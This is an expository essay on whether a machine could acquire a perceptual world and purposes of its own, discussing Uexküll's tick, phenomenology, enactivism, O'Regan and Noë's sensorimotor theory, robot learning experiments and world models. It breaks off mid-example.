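# Could a machine acquire a perceptual world and purposes of its own through computation?

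## What it means to have a world and a purpose

Researchers in artificial intelligence, theoretical biology and phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the standpoint of whoever has it, all study whether a machine could acquire a perceptual world and purposes of its own. Engineers already build machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. It is much less clear whether a body or some other interface, continual interaction and computation are enough for such a machine to live among things that matter to it and pursue ends that no designer or user gave it. Most of the difficulty lies in what "world" and "purpose" mean. Discussion of both terms draws heavily on the Estonian-born biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) and his description of the tick.

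### The tick and its three cues

Uexküll (1934), in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, describes the life of a female tick from mating to death. After mating, she climbs to the tip of a twig. She has no eyes, so she finds her way up using her skin, which is sensitive to light. She waits there until she smells butyric acid from the skin glands of a passing mammal, then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and must climb again. In experiments, ticks offered other fluids behind an artificial membrane drank any liquid of the right temperature. The female feeds once, drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

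He analysed behaviour of this kind as a series of functional cycles. In each cycle, the animal's receptors pick up a property of some object, and this perceptual cue triggers an action. The action changes the object, or the animal's relation to it, in a way that removes the cue and lets another take its place. The tick goes through three such cycles. The smell of butyric acid makes her let go and fall. She lands on the mammal's hair, and the touch of the hair replaces the smell as the cue. Touch makes her run about until she reaches bare skin, where warmth becomes the cue and makes her bore in.

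A mammal's body gives off hundreds of measurable effects, but in Uexküll's account the tick responds to only three. These cues and the actions they trigger make up the tick's Umwelt, the environment as it exists for a particular animal, consisting of what it can sense and act on. The colour of the mammal's coat and the shape of its body are not part of it. Uexküll thought having few cues was useful because it lets an animal act with great certainty. He also reported that the Zoological Institute in Rostock had kept ticks alive without food for eighteen years, and he supposed that time stood still for them while they waited. Biologists have since found that hard ticks also have receptors for phenols and indoles, which ruminants belch up from the gut, so ticks have more than three cues.

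*Mind After Uexküll* (Feiten, 2020) distinguishes a thin and a full sense of the word Umwelt. In the thin sense, an Umwelt is the subset of physical surroundings that an animal's body equips it to detect and affect, and an observer can describe it entirely from outside. In the full sense, it is the world that the individual animal experiences. The animal's nervous system constructs this world by turning stimuli into signs and projecting them outwards as the qualities of things. Uexküll used both senses. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he called the environment "only a piece cut out of its surroundings", which is the thin sense, but his meadow in which every creature moves inside its own soap bubble is plainly a picture of experience. Feiten holds that only the full sense fits Uexküll's project, and argues that selection alone cannot get us there, because if the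 physical world contains no meaning, no subset of it does either. This argument works against anyone who looks for meaning in the surroundings alone. It has less force if meaning is a relation between surroundings and animal, as a key fits only relative to a lock, though such a relation would still leave experience unexplained.

Uexküll would have dismissed the idea of a machine with an Umwelt. He wrote against biologists who took animals for machines, and he insisted that a machine needs an operator while an animal has its operator within it. He argued that a muscle responds to acid, heat or electric current in the same way, by contracting, whereas a bell rings only if something swings its clapper. From this he concluded that a stimulus requires a subject to perceive it. The contrast is weaker than he supposed, because a car alarm also sounds the same siren whether a thief, a cat or thunder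 shakes the car, and few people would infer that the alarm contains a subject. Uexküll's example of the tick therefore offers a vocabulary for describing a world from an agent's side, but it doesn't settle what kind of thing can have such a world.

### Horizon, equipment and the lived body

While Uexküll was studying animals, phenomenologists were asking how a world becomes present to human beings. *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds* (Thompson, 2025) treats this "problem of presence" as the common concern of Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose terms recur throughout the debate about machines.

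Husserl used the term "horizon" for what we perceive of a thing beyond the part in view. A mug on a table shows only one side, but we see it as a whole mug, with a far side that would come into view from the other end of the table. The unseen parts of a thing thus correspond to places from which one could look at it. The thing also has a wider horizon, which includes the table, the room and the street. These expectations can be wrong, as when the house on a stage turns out to be a painted front. The philosopher Alva Noë, in a 2021 restatement of his views, adds that the horizon includes more than shape, since someone who sees a tomato also has some sense that it is edible, that other people can see it and that it costs money.

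Heidegger's expression "being-in-the-world" concerns how people use things. A carpenter putting up a shelf picks up the hammer and uses it, without first observing its weight and deciding that it would do for hammering. The hammer is for the nail, the nail is for the shelf, and the shelf is for the books of somebody who wants to live in the room. Heidegger calls this web of purposes, in which the carpenter is already involved, a "world". The hammer becomes an object to inspect mainly when something goes wrong, for instance when the head works loose. Heidegger did not think that animals had a world in this sense. He called the stone worldless, the animal "world poor" and the human being "world forming". Thompson rejects this ranking, arguing that Heidegger took the adult human as his measure and relied on an outdated picture of animals as captives of instinct. The disagreement matters because,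 on Heidegger's terms, a robot that equalled the tick in every respect would still have no world.

Merleau-Ponty's account of perception centres on the lived body, the body with which one perceives and acts, as distinct from the body that a doctor examines. A person who reaches for the light switch in her own dark bedroom finds it without working out where her hand is. The intentional arc is the loop by which past learning changes how a situation looks, which in turn prompts further skilled action. An experienced driver sees a gap in the traffic as one to pull into, where a passenger who has never driven sees only cars. Maximal grip is the tendency to move until one has the best hold on a thing. A visitor to a gallery steps back from a large canvas and leans in towards a miniature without calculating a distance. Hubert Dreyfus later used the intentional arc and maximal grip to argue against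 artificial intelligence.

The gallery case is also a simple example of what philosophers call normativity, the existence of a standard by which things can go well or badly. The visitor can stand too close or too far away to see well. That standard comes from her own seeing, so no curator needs to mark the correct spot on the floor. An autofocus camera also settles on a best setting, but its manufacturer decided what counts as a sharp picture.

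### Bringing forth a world

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch combined these philosophical ideas with biology in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the founding book of the enactive approach. On this approach, a living being brings forth a meaningful world through its own activity instead of representing a ready-made one. The book defines cognition as "a history of structural coupling that brings forth a world". Structural coupling is repeated interaction between a system and its surroundings, in which the system's structure determines which changes the surroundings can trigger in it.

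Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, explained the idea with a bacterium in a sugar solution. An observer can describe how sucrose diffuses, how it crosses a membrane and how a beating flagellum pushes against the liquid. Varela used "environment" for what such a description covers, and "world" for surroundings that have significance for the organism. Sucrose is food only because a bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of it and uses it to keep itself going. The world depends on the physical regularities of the environment, but it also contains this significance, which would disappear without the bacterium.

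Varela had earlier tried to show the same thing with a computer model in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation* (1988). The model uses simple units, each of which receives the states of its two neighbours and passes its own state back to them. He joined these units into a ring and let it drift through a random scatter of zeros and ones, where each encounter could alter a unit's state. Under one rule, an odd number of successive disturbances at the same spot changes the pattern of the whole ring, while an even number leaves it unchanged. This distinction between odd and even arises from the ring's structure and its history of encounters, without a programmer having written a detector for odd sequences. Varela took this as a clear example of how a system determines what is relevant to it.

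The ring is a program that odd sequences affect, but no pattern is better or worse for it than any other. Events are relevant to it only in the sense that some have effects and others do not, which is also true of a coin-operated lock that opens for one shape of coin. Nothing is at stake for the ring, whereas some encounters help the bacterium to continue and others destroy it. Enactive writers use the term sense-making for how an agent evaluates and responds to its surroundings according to what they mean for its own continuation.

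The phrase "bringing forth a world" has puzzled sympathetic readers as well as hostile ones. In a comment on Thompson's blog post *The Enactive Approach*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objected that it amounts either to idealism, the doctrine that reality depends on minds, or to a confusion of the outside world with the brain's internal model of it. He said that nobody denies that organisms interact closely with their surroundings, and that the best explanation of how they do so is that they build and use such a model. Thompson replied that he intended neither idealism nor this confusion. By a world he meant something like a biologist's niche. The chemistry of sucrose and heavy metals does not depend on the cell, but the fact that sucrose attracts the cell and heavy metals repel it depends partly on the cell's metabolism. He added that people who speak of representations in the brain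 rarely explain how a pattern of firing comes to mean anything. His reply clears him of idealism but does not show that organisms manage without internal models, since a creature could have a niche and also use a model to navigate it. Piccinini also offered a definition of representation in terms of biological function, which Thompson declined to discuss at length.

Noë, who also calls his theory enactive, long defended a more modest claim, which he put in 2021 as "We make experience, not the world". *Precis of Action in perception* (Noë 2006) takes as its model a blind person who taps her way round a cluttered room and discovers it bit by bit through skilled movement. He argues that all perception works this way. The far side of a tomato is present to a perceiver because she knows, in a practical way, how to bring it into view. On this view, presence is a matter of having access to something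 that was already there.

Thompson replies that Noë's own theory supports the stronger claim. In that theory, a line looks straight because stimulation of the eye stays the same as the eye moves along it, whereas moving along a curve changes the stimulation. These regularities belong to the whole loop of movement and stimulation. The psychologist James Gibson had instead located them in the light itself, where an animal merely picks them up. Thompson argues that if Noë is right and Gibson is wrong, the things we perceive are stable patterns of interaction that include the perceiver, who helps to make them what they are. He cites experiments by Mark Wexler in which people judged depth and shape differently when their own movement changed the visual scene than when they received the same change passively. He also points to colour, which differs between species in ways that no single scale can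 capture, and to niche construction, in which animals physically alter their world by building nests, cutting trails and damming rivers.

The disagreement is partly about the word "world". Thompson uses it for the situations in which people and animals find themselves, which have a foreground and background, rather than for the universe of physics, which does not. On this definition, he no longer appears to claim that organisms create mountains, and Noë now grants that to act is to alter one's situation "and so, in that sense, to make it". They still disagree about whether a perceiver's activity shapes only how things appear or also what the perceived things are. Wexler's results do not settle this, because Noë can say that self-movement changes how a shape appears, and a defender of internal models can say that the brain receives motor signals in only one of the conditions.

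On Noë's account, a machine would need practical knowledge of how its movements change what it senses in order to have a perceptual world. He treats this knowledge as something a whole animal achieves, so a program that labels photographs would not qualify. Thompson also requires that the machine be something for which surroundings can be good or bad.

### Computation, robots and simulations

Computation is the transformation of states according to rules that a Turing machine could follow, whatever material carries it out. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. A clerk with a pencil, a set of brass gears and a silicon chip perform the same computation if they add the same two numbers by the same rule. A neural network that learns by adjusting its connections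 after every error is also computing, because a Turing machine could make the same adjustments.

Arguments about whether machines can have worlds often go wrong because they confuse a program, a program that controls a robot, and a simulation of an organism. A chess program turns one arrangement of symbols into another. It needs no board, and the person who reads the output connects it to any actual game. When a program controls a robot, sensory input changes the program's states, which drive the motors, and the robot's movement then changes the input. This closed loop is called sensorimotor coupling. Computation is only part of the loop, which also includes wheels that slip, a battery that drains and a floor that provides friction. If a robot came to have a world, we would still have to ask how much the computation contributed and how much the body did.

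In a simulation of an organism, states of the program represent both the organism and its surroundings. Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a well-known example in 1974, in which particles on a grid link into a closed chain, a simulated membrane that tends to repair itself when a link decays. They meant it to illustrate autopoiesis, the continual self-production that they took to define a living cell. The simulated membrane holds in no actual chemicals, and the computer would run equally well if the membrane fell apart. Varela concluded that simulations "can only be a help, not a reconstitution", because an organism's identity is inseparable from its history of coupling with actual surroundings. In the same paper, he characterises life by a process, without essential reference to the materials that carry it out. An opponent can reasonably ask why that process should count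 as life in chemistry but not in a computer, particularly if the computer controls a body that can break.

### Four questions

People who ask whether a machine could have a world and purposes may be asking any of the following.

- Competence: can the machine act effectively in its surroundings?
- Standpoint: can things go well or badly for the machine itself, and so matter to it?
- Ownership: can it have intrinsic goals, which arise from its own organisation and which no designer or user assigned?
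- Experience: would it be like anything to be that machine?

A thermostat has a very simple competence. It senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on below twenty degrees and off above, which in turn changes the temperature it senses. The householder sets the standard it meets. If she turns the dial to five degrees, the thermostat works as well as before, and a freezing room is bad for her and her pipes but not for the thermostat. Competence at this level gives no reason to think the thermostat has a standpoint.

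A robot vacuum cleaner is a fair test of whether greater competence gives a machine purposes of its own. It maps a flat, stops at the top of the stairs, works round chair legs and drives back to its charger when the battery runs low. Running out of power does it little harm, although its return to the charger looks like care for itself. It can sit undamaged in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery and start again when someone charges it. The manufacturer chose the battery level at which it turns back, and a software update could make it run flat every day without anything in the machine registering a loss. An opponent may answer that evolution gave human beings hunger much as engineers gave the cleaner its battery threshold, so a goal can be an individual's own even if it originated outside that individual. This reply has some weight, because it shows that ownership cannot depend simply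 on where a goal first came from. Defenders of intrinsic goals must therefore say what else in the agent's present organisation makes a goal its own.

Enactive theorists hold that a bacterium, unlike the cleaner, has purposes of its own. It is far less versatile, but it must keep taking in material to go on existing, so sucrose is good for it and poison is bad, whatever any observer wants. Others doubt that even a bacterium has purposes. *Living systems*, a paper that compares the enactive approach with Maturana's later work, notes that scientists do not usually explain natural phenomena by purposes, and asks whether living things are different enough to justify an exception. Varela himself denied that he was introducing purposes when he wrote that a cell acts so that its identity continues.

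Even if sucrose does matter to the bacterium, the bacterium may still lack a purpose of its own, because what an organism pursues can differ from what benefits it. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards certain chemicals that it cannot use as food, provided that its receptors bind them. The cell's need for food therefore does not by itself determine what it swims towards. Perhaps the bacterium has the goal of feeding and sometimes errs, or perhaps it has no goal, only receptors that usually lead it to what it needs. Both descriptions are consistent with the fact that it starves without sugar.

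Whether a creature that has a world also experiences it is a further question. Some enactivists accept that cells make sense of their surroundings, but object when colleagues describe cells in words taken from human experience, which they would keep for sentient animals. Feiten instead reads Uexküll as saying that to have an Umwelt is to experience it, and contrasts this with Andy Clark's view that a simple robot might have an Umwelt and experience nothing. A biologist could trace every step from receptor to flagellum, and agree that the sugar keeps the cell alive, without learning whether swimming towards it feels like anything to the cell.

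## Learning to perceive by moving

Noë worked out his account of perception with the experimental psychologist Kevin O'Regan. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) argued that seeing is a way of exploring one's surroundings, and that it depends on knowing how sensory input changes with movement. They called these regular changes sensorimotor contingencies. Engineers can apply their theory by building a machine that moves, records its own sensor readings and looks for these regularities itself.

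### Mastery of sensorimotor contingencies

O'Regan and Noë ask the reader to imagine engineers steering a submersible round the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster tangles its control cable, connecting every dial and lever to the wrong thing. The engineers can press buttons and watch how the readings change until they know which signals come from the cameras and which lever drives which motor. The brain starts from a similar position because nothing about a nerve impulse from the eye marks it as visual. The brain has to rely on how its inputs change when the body moves.

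Suppose a woman is looking at a lamp on a table. If she turns her eyes to the right, everything in view slides to the left together. If she keeps still and someone carries the lamp to the left, only the lamp slides, covering one part of the wall and uncovering another. She can bring the lamp back to the centre of her view by following it with her eyes, but then the rest of the room slides to the right. If she closes her eyes, she stops seeing the lamp and the room but still hears the refrigerator hum. As she walks towards the refrigerator, the hum gets louder but its pitch stays the same.

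On this theory, seeing differs from hearing because the two follow different rules of this sort. In 1838 the physiologist Johannes Müller attributed the difference to the nerves that carry the signals. O'Regan and Noë object that nobody has explained why activity in one set of nerves should feel visual and activity in another set auditory.

Some contingencies depend on the eye, such as the way an image shifts and distorts across a curved retina. Others depend on the object, such as the way a coin looks round from the front and elliptical from the side. People who gain their sight late in life can find this astonishing. A boy whom the surgeon William Cheselden treated for cataracts in 1728 could not understand how his father's large face fitted into a locket. Touch has no equivalent, since a hand can close round a coin from all sides and does not feel it shrink with distance. O'Regan and Noë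 propose that the visual quality of a shape is the set of distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved.

Noë's rule for straight lines is that stimulation stays the same as the eye moves along them. This would hold even if the retina were crumpled or the fibres of the optic nerve scrambled, so the rule identifies straightness whatever code the sensors use. A robot could therefore, in principle, discover the rule without a programmer telling it how its camera is wired.

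A perceiver does not need to be able to state these rules. O'Regan and Noë mean practical knowledge, which becomes noticeable when new glasses make the room seem to swim until the wearer gets used to them. Their example of such knowledge is a guided missile. When the missile turns left, the image of its target shifts right, and when it slows, the image shrinks in a predictable way. A working guidance system uses these changes to stay on course, but a broken one may receive the same images and fail to use them.

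O'Regan and Noë argue that mastery alone is not awareness. A driver deep in conversation follows the car ahead without noticing that it is red, and in this respect he is like an automatic pilot. He becomes aware of the colour when he also uses it in thinking, planning or speech. O'Regan and Noë apply this condition to any "creature (or a machine for that matter)" and treat awareness as a matter of degree.

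They also hold that the outside world "serves as its own, external, representation", so a viewer who can look at a room again doesn't need to store a detailed picture of it. O'Regan had helped to discover change blindness, in which people miss a large change to a scene if a flicker hides the moment it happens. The theory predicts such failures, but they could also occur if viewers store a detailed picture and fail to compare it with the new one. The brain must also retain the rules, and someone who believes in internal models, such as Piccinini, can fairly call them a model.

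### The kitten carousel

The best-known experiment on self-produced movement is older than the theory. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported on ten pairs of kittens that they had reared mainly in the dark. Each pair spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked about in a harness, and a pivoting bar transferred its movements and turns to a small gondola that carried the other kitten. Both kittens saw much the same movement of the stripes, but only the first produced it by walking.

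Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens could use their eyes. They lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it would stretch out its paws, and moved a hand towards its face to see whether it would blink. They also placed each kitten on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens reached, blinked and stepped down on the shallow side. The passive kittens did not reach or blink, and they chose between the two sides as if by chance. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they too behaved normally.

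The experiment is good evidence that watching a moving scene is not enough to develop visually guided behaviour. It is weaker evidence about perception, because every test required the kitten to do something. A passive kitten may have seen the drop but not learned to use what it saw to place its feet. It may also have paid little attention to stripes that moved past regardless of what it did.

Human infants appear to manage part of the task before they can crawl or walk. Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the nineteenth century, as others did later, that an inexperienced infant could not tell whether an image shifts because the infant moves or because the object does. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) tested sixteen-week-old infants in a moving chair. The infants responded differently to an object's real movement than to shifts caused only by their own motion, and they used only the real movement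 to perceive a partly hidden object as a single thing. Kellman and colleagues consider the evidence on this last ability consistent with unlearned mechanisms. O'Regan and Noë can accept this, since their theory concerns what mastery is and leaves open how a creature acquires it. But the result counts against reading the kitten experiment as showing that each perceiver must learn every contingency through its own actions.

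### Seeing through the skin

Sensory substitution, in which a device delivers through one sense the information people normally get through another, provides a more direct test. In the late 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built a chair for blind people with 400 vibrating pins in its back, which reproduced a camera's image as a coarse pattern on the sitter's skin. At first people felt only vibration. With practice, those who moved the camera themselves learned to recognise objects and began to report that the objects were in front of them, while those who kept still as someone else aimed the camera continued to feel a pattern on their backs. Bach-y-Rita described one practised user who, when an experimenter zoomed the lens without warning, threw up his arms and lurched backwards, away from the object that seemed to be rushing at him, even though the pins were behind him.

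The device left the nerves of the skin as they were and changed only how their activity depended on movement. If Müller had been right, practice should have made people better at interpreting touches, but they should not have come to perceive objects in the room instead of on their skin. Bach-y-Rita's users, however, knew that the chair contained a camera and that it pointed at things, so they had information beyond how the touches changed with movement.

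In *Perceiving at a distance*, Lenay (2021) examines how much this knowledge contributes. His own apparatus, the Distal Glove, has one light-sensitive cell on a finger and one vibrator in the other hand, which buzzes whenever the cell points at a lamp. After a few minutes, blindfolded users can tell the lamp's direction and distance, and they stop noticing the buzzing.

The geometry explains where the distance comes from. In the simplest version, the arm swings about the shoulder and the hand turns at the end of the arm. Let *b* be the length of the arm, *L* the distance from shoulder to lamp, and α the angle by which the arm swings away from the lamp. To keep pointing at the lamp, the hand must turn back by

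β = α + arctan( *b* sin α / (*L* − *b* cos α) ).

If a user's arm is 60 centimetres long and the lamp is 1.2 metres away, then to stay aimed at the lamp, the hand must turn back about two degrees for every degree the arm swings. If the lamp is six metres away, the hand must turn back only about 1.1 degrees. The rule changes with distance, and a user who has mastered the rule for one distance can aim at a lamp that far away from anywhere within reach.

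Yet people can master such a rule without perceiving anything at a distance. Lenay cites a 1986 experiment in which William Epstein and colleagues gave blindfolded people a camera-and-pins device without telling them what it did. The participants discovered the relation between their movements and the vibrations but did not connect it with objects away from their bodies. Malika Auvray and colleagues obtained similar results in 2005 with a device that turned images into sound. The only change that helped significantly was giving people a piece of cardboard that they could move in front of them to interrupt the signal. In 2010 Joshua Siegle and William Warren found that users of a device like the Distal Glove judged distance correctly only if they attended to the target rather than the feel of their own arm.

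Lenay adds a geometric argument. If one plots β against α, the rule for a given lamp becomes a curve on a sheet of paper. A person could trace that curve with a fingertip as a raised line, feeling a buzz at each crossing. She would master the same relation between movement and sensation as someone who perceives the lamp across the room, but she would perceive a shape under her finger. Lenay concludes that no such rule can force a perceiver to experience an object as distant, and he looks for what is missing in encounters with other people, who may or may not notice us.

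The argument holds for a perceiver with one lamp, two joints and one on-off signal. It is less clear that it holds for ordinary vision, where a near object also hides what is behind it, looks larger as one approaches and comes within reach of the hand. Lenay regards the cardboard as a hint that the cause of the signal lay elsewhere. A defender of the theory can reply that the cardboard was one more contingency, of the kind that distinguishes a distant object from a line under the finger.

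### Finding space from inside

Whether sensorimotor contingencies contain enough information to recover the structure of space is a mathematical question, separate from what distance feels like. In *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) gave a procedure for recovering that structure. They simulated an organism whose brain is connected arbitrarily to its sensors and muscles. The brain has no map of the body and no information that anything exists outside the body, and it can only issue commands and record inputs.

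The procedure relies on an idea of the mathematician Henri Poincaré, that to locate an object is to know which movements would reach it. Suppose an object moves one metre away from the organism and so looks smaller. The organism can walk one metre forward and restore the original input. If the object changes colour instead, no walking will restore it. Movements that can cancel a change in the surroundings are called compensable, and they are how space shows up in the organism's inputs. The Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation* of a later reimplementation writes the condition as

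φ(*M*₀, *E*₀) = φ(*M*₀ + d*M*, *E*₀ + d*E*),

where φ gives the sensory input for a motor state *M* and a state of the environment *E*. The change d*M* in the motor state exactly offsets the change d*E* in the environment.

The brain begins by holding still. Inputs that never change while it does so, such as the feel of its joints, tell it only about its own body, and it sets them aside. Using the remaining inputs, it estimates three numbers with a standard statistical technique that finds how many independent quantities are needed to describe a set of data:

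- *p*, the number of independent ways in which the input changes when only the body moves
- *e*, the number of independent ways in which it changes when only the environment moves
- *b*, the number of independent ways in which it changes when both move

Some sensory changes can come from either the body or the environment. For example, the image of an object shrinks in the same way whether the object or the organism moves away. Adding *p* and *e* counts these shared changes twice, and *b* counts them once, so the number of shared changes is *d* = *p* + *e* − *b*. Small changes due to the body form one vector space, small changes due to the environment form another, and *d* is the dimension of their intersection. A vector space that contains a change also contains its opposite, so the body can undo any shared change that the environment produces.

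The simplest case is a creature on a rail, facing a lamp that can slide along the rail and change colour. When the creature moves, only the lamp's apparent size changes, so *p* is 1. The lamp can change in both apparent size and colour, so *e* is 2. When the creature and the lamp both move, still only size and colour can vary, so *b* is 2. The formula gives 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which is correct because the creature's world has one dimension. Colour does not add a dimension because the creature cannot undo a change of colour by moving.

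In three-dimensional space the procedure should give six, because it counts the independent ways of moving a rigid object, which can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. Suppose an organism has two eyes that can each move and turn freely, and it faces three lamps of constant brightness. Each eye needs three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, so *p* is 12. Each lamp needs three numbers for its position, so *e* is 9. But the input depends only on how the eyes and lamps lie relative to one another, so shifting or turning the whole arrangement in any of the six ways does not change the input. Hence *b* is 15 instead of 21, and 12 + 9 − 15 = 6.

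The method has limits that the formula does not show. The organism can keep its own body still but not its environment, so it needs periods when its surroundings don't change, which an experimenter can provide in a simulation. It may also count changes that have nothing to do with space. If the lamps could all brighten together and the organism could narrow its pupils to cancel the brightening, the count would be seven. The brain would have found all the changes it can compensate for, and these overlap with what we call space but don't quite match it.

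Knowing how many dimensions space has is also far less than having a map of it. In a follow-up, *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues simulated a body with several senses and looked for motor commands that would move an unknown body in basic ways, such as in a straight line. Laflaquière (2020) went further in *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration* and had an agent build its own coordinate system. Roboticists usually give a robot its *x*, *y* and *z* axes and a model of how its motors move it. Laflaquière's agent instead learned to predict what it would sense after each movement. Many postures of a jointed arm put a sensor in the same place, where it registers the same things, so it is efficient to give all those postures a single internal code. The resulting codes had the same number of dimensions as the external space and a similarly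 regular spacing. Large learned world models use prediction on a much greater scale.

Other researchers build the geometry into the agent and study how it affects behaviour. *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent's internal space* (2025) compares simulated agents that look for an object whose position is uncertain. Some represent space with ordinary Euclidean geometry, and others with projective geometry, in which nearby things appear larger, as in a perspective drawing. The projective agents approached the object because getting closer increased the information they expected to gain. For the Euclidean agents, moving was no better than staying put. Geometry can therefore influence what an agent does, provided the agent already seeks information, as the designers had made these agents do.

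### Robots that learn what their movements do

Real robots have used contingencies to tell things apart. In 2011 the neuroscientists Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel turned O'Regan and Noë's theory into a controller that learns how probable each sensor reading is, given the robot's current action and its recent actions and readings. The following year they tested the approach with the roboticist Matej Hoffmann and others on Puppy, a four-legged robot that ran over several kinds of ground. Programs identified the ground better from the sensor readings and the gait that produced them than from the readings alone, and better still with a longer history of gaits. A soft surface and a slippery one may jolt a trotting robot in similar ways but affect it differently when it changes gait. Puppy then used what it had learned to choose gaits that kept it stable.

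A robot can also find the boundaries of objects by pushing them. In 2003 Giorgio Metta and Paul Fitzpatrick had a humanoid robot sweep its arm across a table. When the hand bumped into something, one patch of the image suddenly moved as a unit, and the robot treated that patch as an object. A white cup on a white cloth may be hard to pick out in a still image, but if the arm nudges the cup, the robot can distinguish it from the cloth by its motion.

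Engineers have applied the same principle to a robot's own body. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson describe a four-legged robot they built that started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It moved, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models of itself that could explain the result. It then chose a movement for which the models predicted different results, so that each trial would rule out as many models as possible. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a new way to walk.

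More recent systems can control robots whose bodies are hard for engineers to model. Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, filmed robots making random movements and trained a neural network on the video. For every visible point on a robot, the network predicts how that point will shift after a small change in each motor command. This relation between command and visible movement is almost exactly what O'Regan and Noë call a sensorimotor contingency. After training, the system needed only a single camera to control several robots, including a soft hand that moves by air pressure. But the cameras film the robot from across the room, so the network learns how the robot's body moves as seen from outside, not how the world looks from the robot's own position as it moves, which is what a kitten learns.

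### A standard for doing well

These machines acquire structure that nobody wrote into them, including the dimensions of space, the boundaries of objects and the layout of a body. This makes them more competent, but it does not by itself give them a standpoint from which things can go well or badly for them. Puppy learned which gaits would keep it stable on each surface, but its designers decided that it should seek stability. If they had rewarded it for falling over, it would have used the same contingencies to fall over more reliably.

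In discussing the missile, O'Regan and Noë come close to conceding that their theory presupposes a purpose. They write that mastery makes sense only in relation to a system's behaviour and purpose in its usual setting. If a fairground bought the missile's guidance system for a ride, it would need to make frightening lunges that a weapon should avoid, so mastery would mean obeying different rules. Even the broken missile has mastery of a sort, though not a useful one. This presupposition is a problem for anyone who hopes that a machine will acquire purposes by mastering contingencies, though not for an account of animals, which already have needs.

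Lenay thinks that enactive theories of life face a related problem. He distinguishes "being a stake" from "having a stake". An organism's survival is at stake in what happens to it, but the organism has a stake only if the alternatives are present to it as alternatives, so that it can anticipate a danger. Otherwise it would have only the current interaction, "without fear and without hope". The sensorimotor theory helps here, because knowing a contingency means being ready for what one would sense if one moved. O'Regan and Noë quote the philosopher Gilbert Ryle on a man looking at a thimble, who is prepared for how it would look from nearer or further away even if he never moves. Mastery of these contingencies gives a perceiver a range of possible movements and their results, but it does not make any of those results better than another.

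In his later book *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011), O'Regan described another feature of the senses, their power to seize attention, which he called grabbiness. A flash at the edge of vision draws the eyes towards it in a way that a stored memory does not. A machine with grabby senses would have priorities of a kind, since some events would interrupt whatever it was doing, but those priorities need not matter to the machine itself. A smoke detector can interrupt a factory line, for example, and the interruption matters only to the people who work there. Other theorists look for a standard of what matters to a system in patterns of movement that keep themselves going, as habits do.

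### Whether mastery explains experience

O'Regan and Noë meant their theory to explain conscious vision as well as skilled behaviour. *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision* (Blackmore, 2001) called it the best attempt so far to explain both without a Cartesian theatre, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for an imaginary place in the brain where experience is displayed. Many others have doubted that it explains experience at all.

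Some critics point to people who see or hear without moving. A patient who wakes during surgery while a drug keeps her muscles paralysed may later report what the surgeons said. O'Regan and Noë can answer that she still knows how the sounds would change if she turned her head. They make the same point about a blind person who holds a bottle with a still hand and feels a whole bottle, because he is ready for the neck above and the label below. But they also require a perceiver to be exploring and exercising its mastery of such changes at the time. If readiness alone counts as exercising that mastery, the theory depends less on movement and more on what the brain has stored.

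Dreams raise a similar difficulty. A dreamer has visual experience with her eyes shut, and blinking makes no difference to it. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the brain registers such a break in the rules and gives the impression that something unusual is happening. But most dreamers notice nothing unusual until they wake up.

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accepted much of the theory, but in 2001 they objected to its implication that every difference in sensorimotor contingencies makes a difference to experience. They called this sensorimotor chauvinism. Two people whose eyes jump at very slightly different speeds have different contingencies, yet it is hard to believe that they must therefore see differently. A defender could restrict the claim to differences that affect what a perceiver can do, but the theory would then need an independent account of which differences those are.

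Awareness, as O’Regan and Noë define it, may not be the same thing as experience. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and speech, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like. O’Regan and Noë define awareness by availability, so the chatting driver counts as unaware of the red car. Yet it seems at least possible that red was part of his experience and he made no use of it.

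O'Regan and Noë would reject the assumption that experience is something extra that a mechanism has to produce. They argue against rival theories that even if 40-hertz oscillations in the brain accompanied every conscious experience, one could still ask why oscillations should feel like anything. Critics can ask the same question about mastery. O'Regan and Noë reply that riding a horse feels different from riding a motorcycle because the rider does different things and gets different results, and nobody looks for an essence of horse riding in the nerves. In their view, the feel of seeing likewise consists of what the perceiver does and is ready to do. The comparison explains why two experiences differ, but it assumes a rider who already feels something. If the reply is correct, a robot that mastered the contingencies of vision and used them in its planning would see in the full sense.

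## Learning a world by prediction

O'Regan and Noë argued that a viewer who can look at a room again has little need to store a picture of it. But an agent cannot look at the result of an action it has not yet taken, so to plan, it must anticipate that result. Engineers try to give machines this ability by training a world model, a program that learns to predict what an agent will sense next, often given an action the agent might take. A world model can chain thousands of sensorimotor contingencies together.

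### How a world model works

Suppose a robot has to push a mug along a table until it stands about 6 centimetres from the edge.

1. An encoder *e* turns the camera image *o*ₜ, which may contain millions of numbers, into a shorter code, *z*ₜ = *e*(*o*ₜ). Real codes still contain many numbers, but suppose this one contains only the mug's distance from the edge, 30 centimetres.
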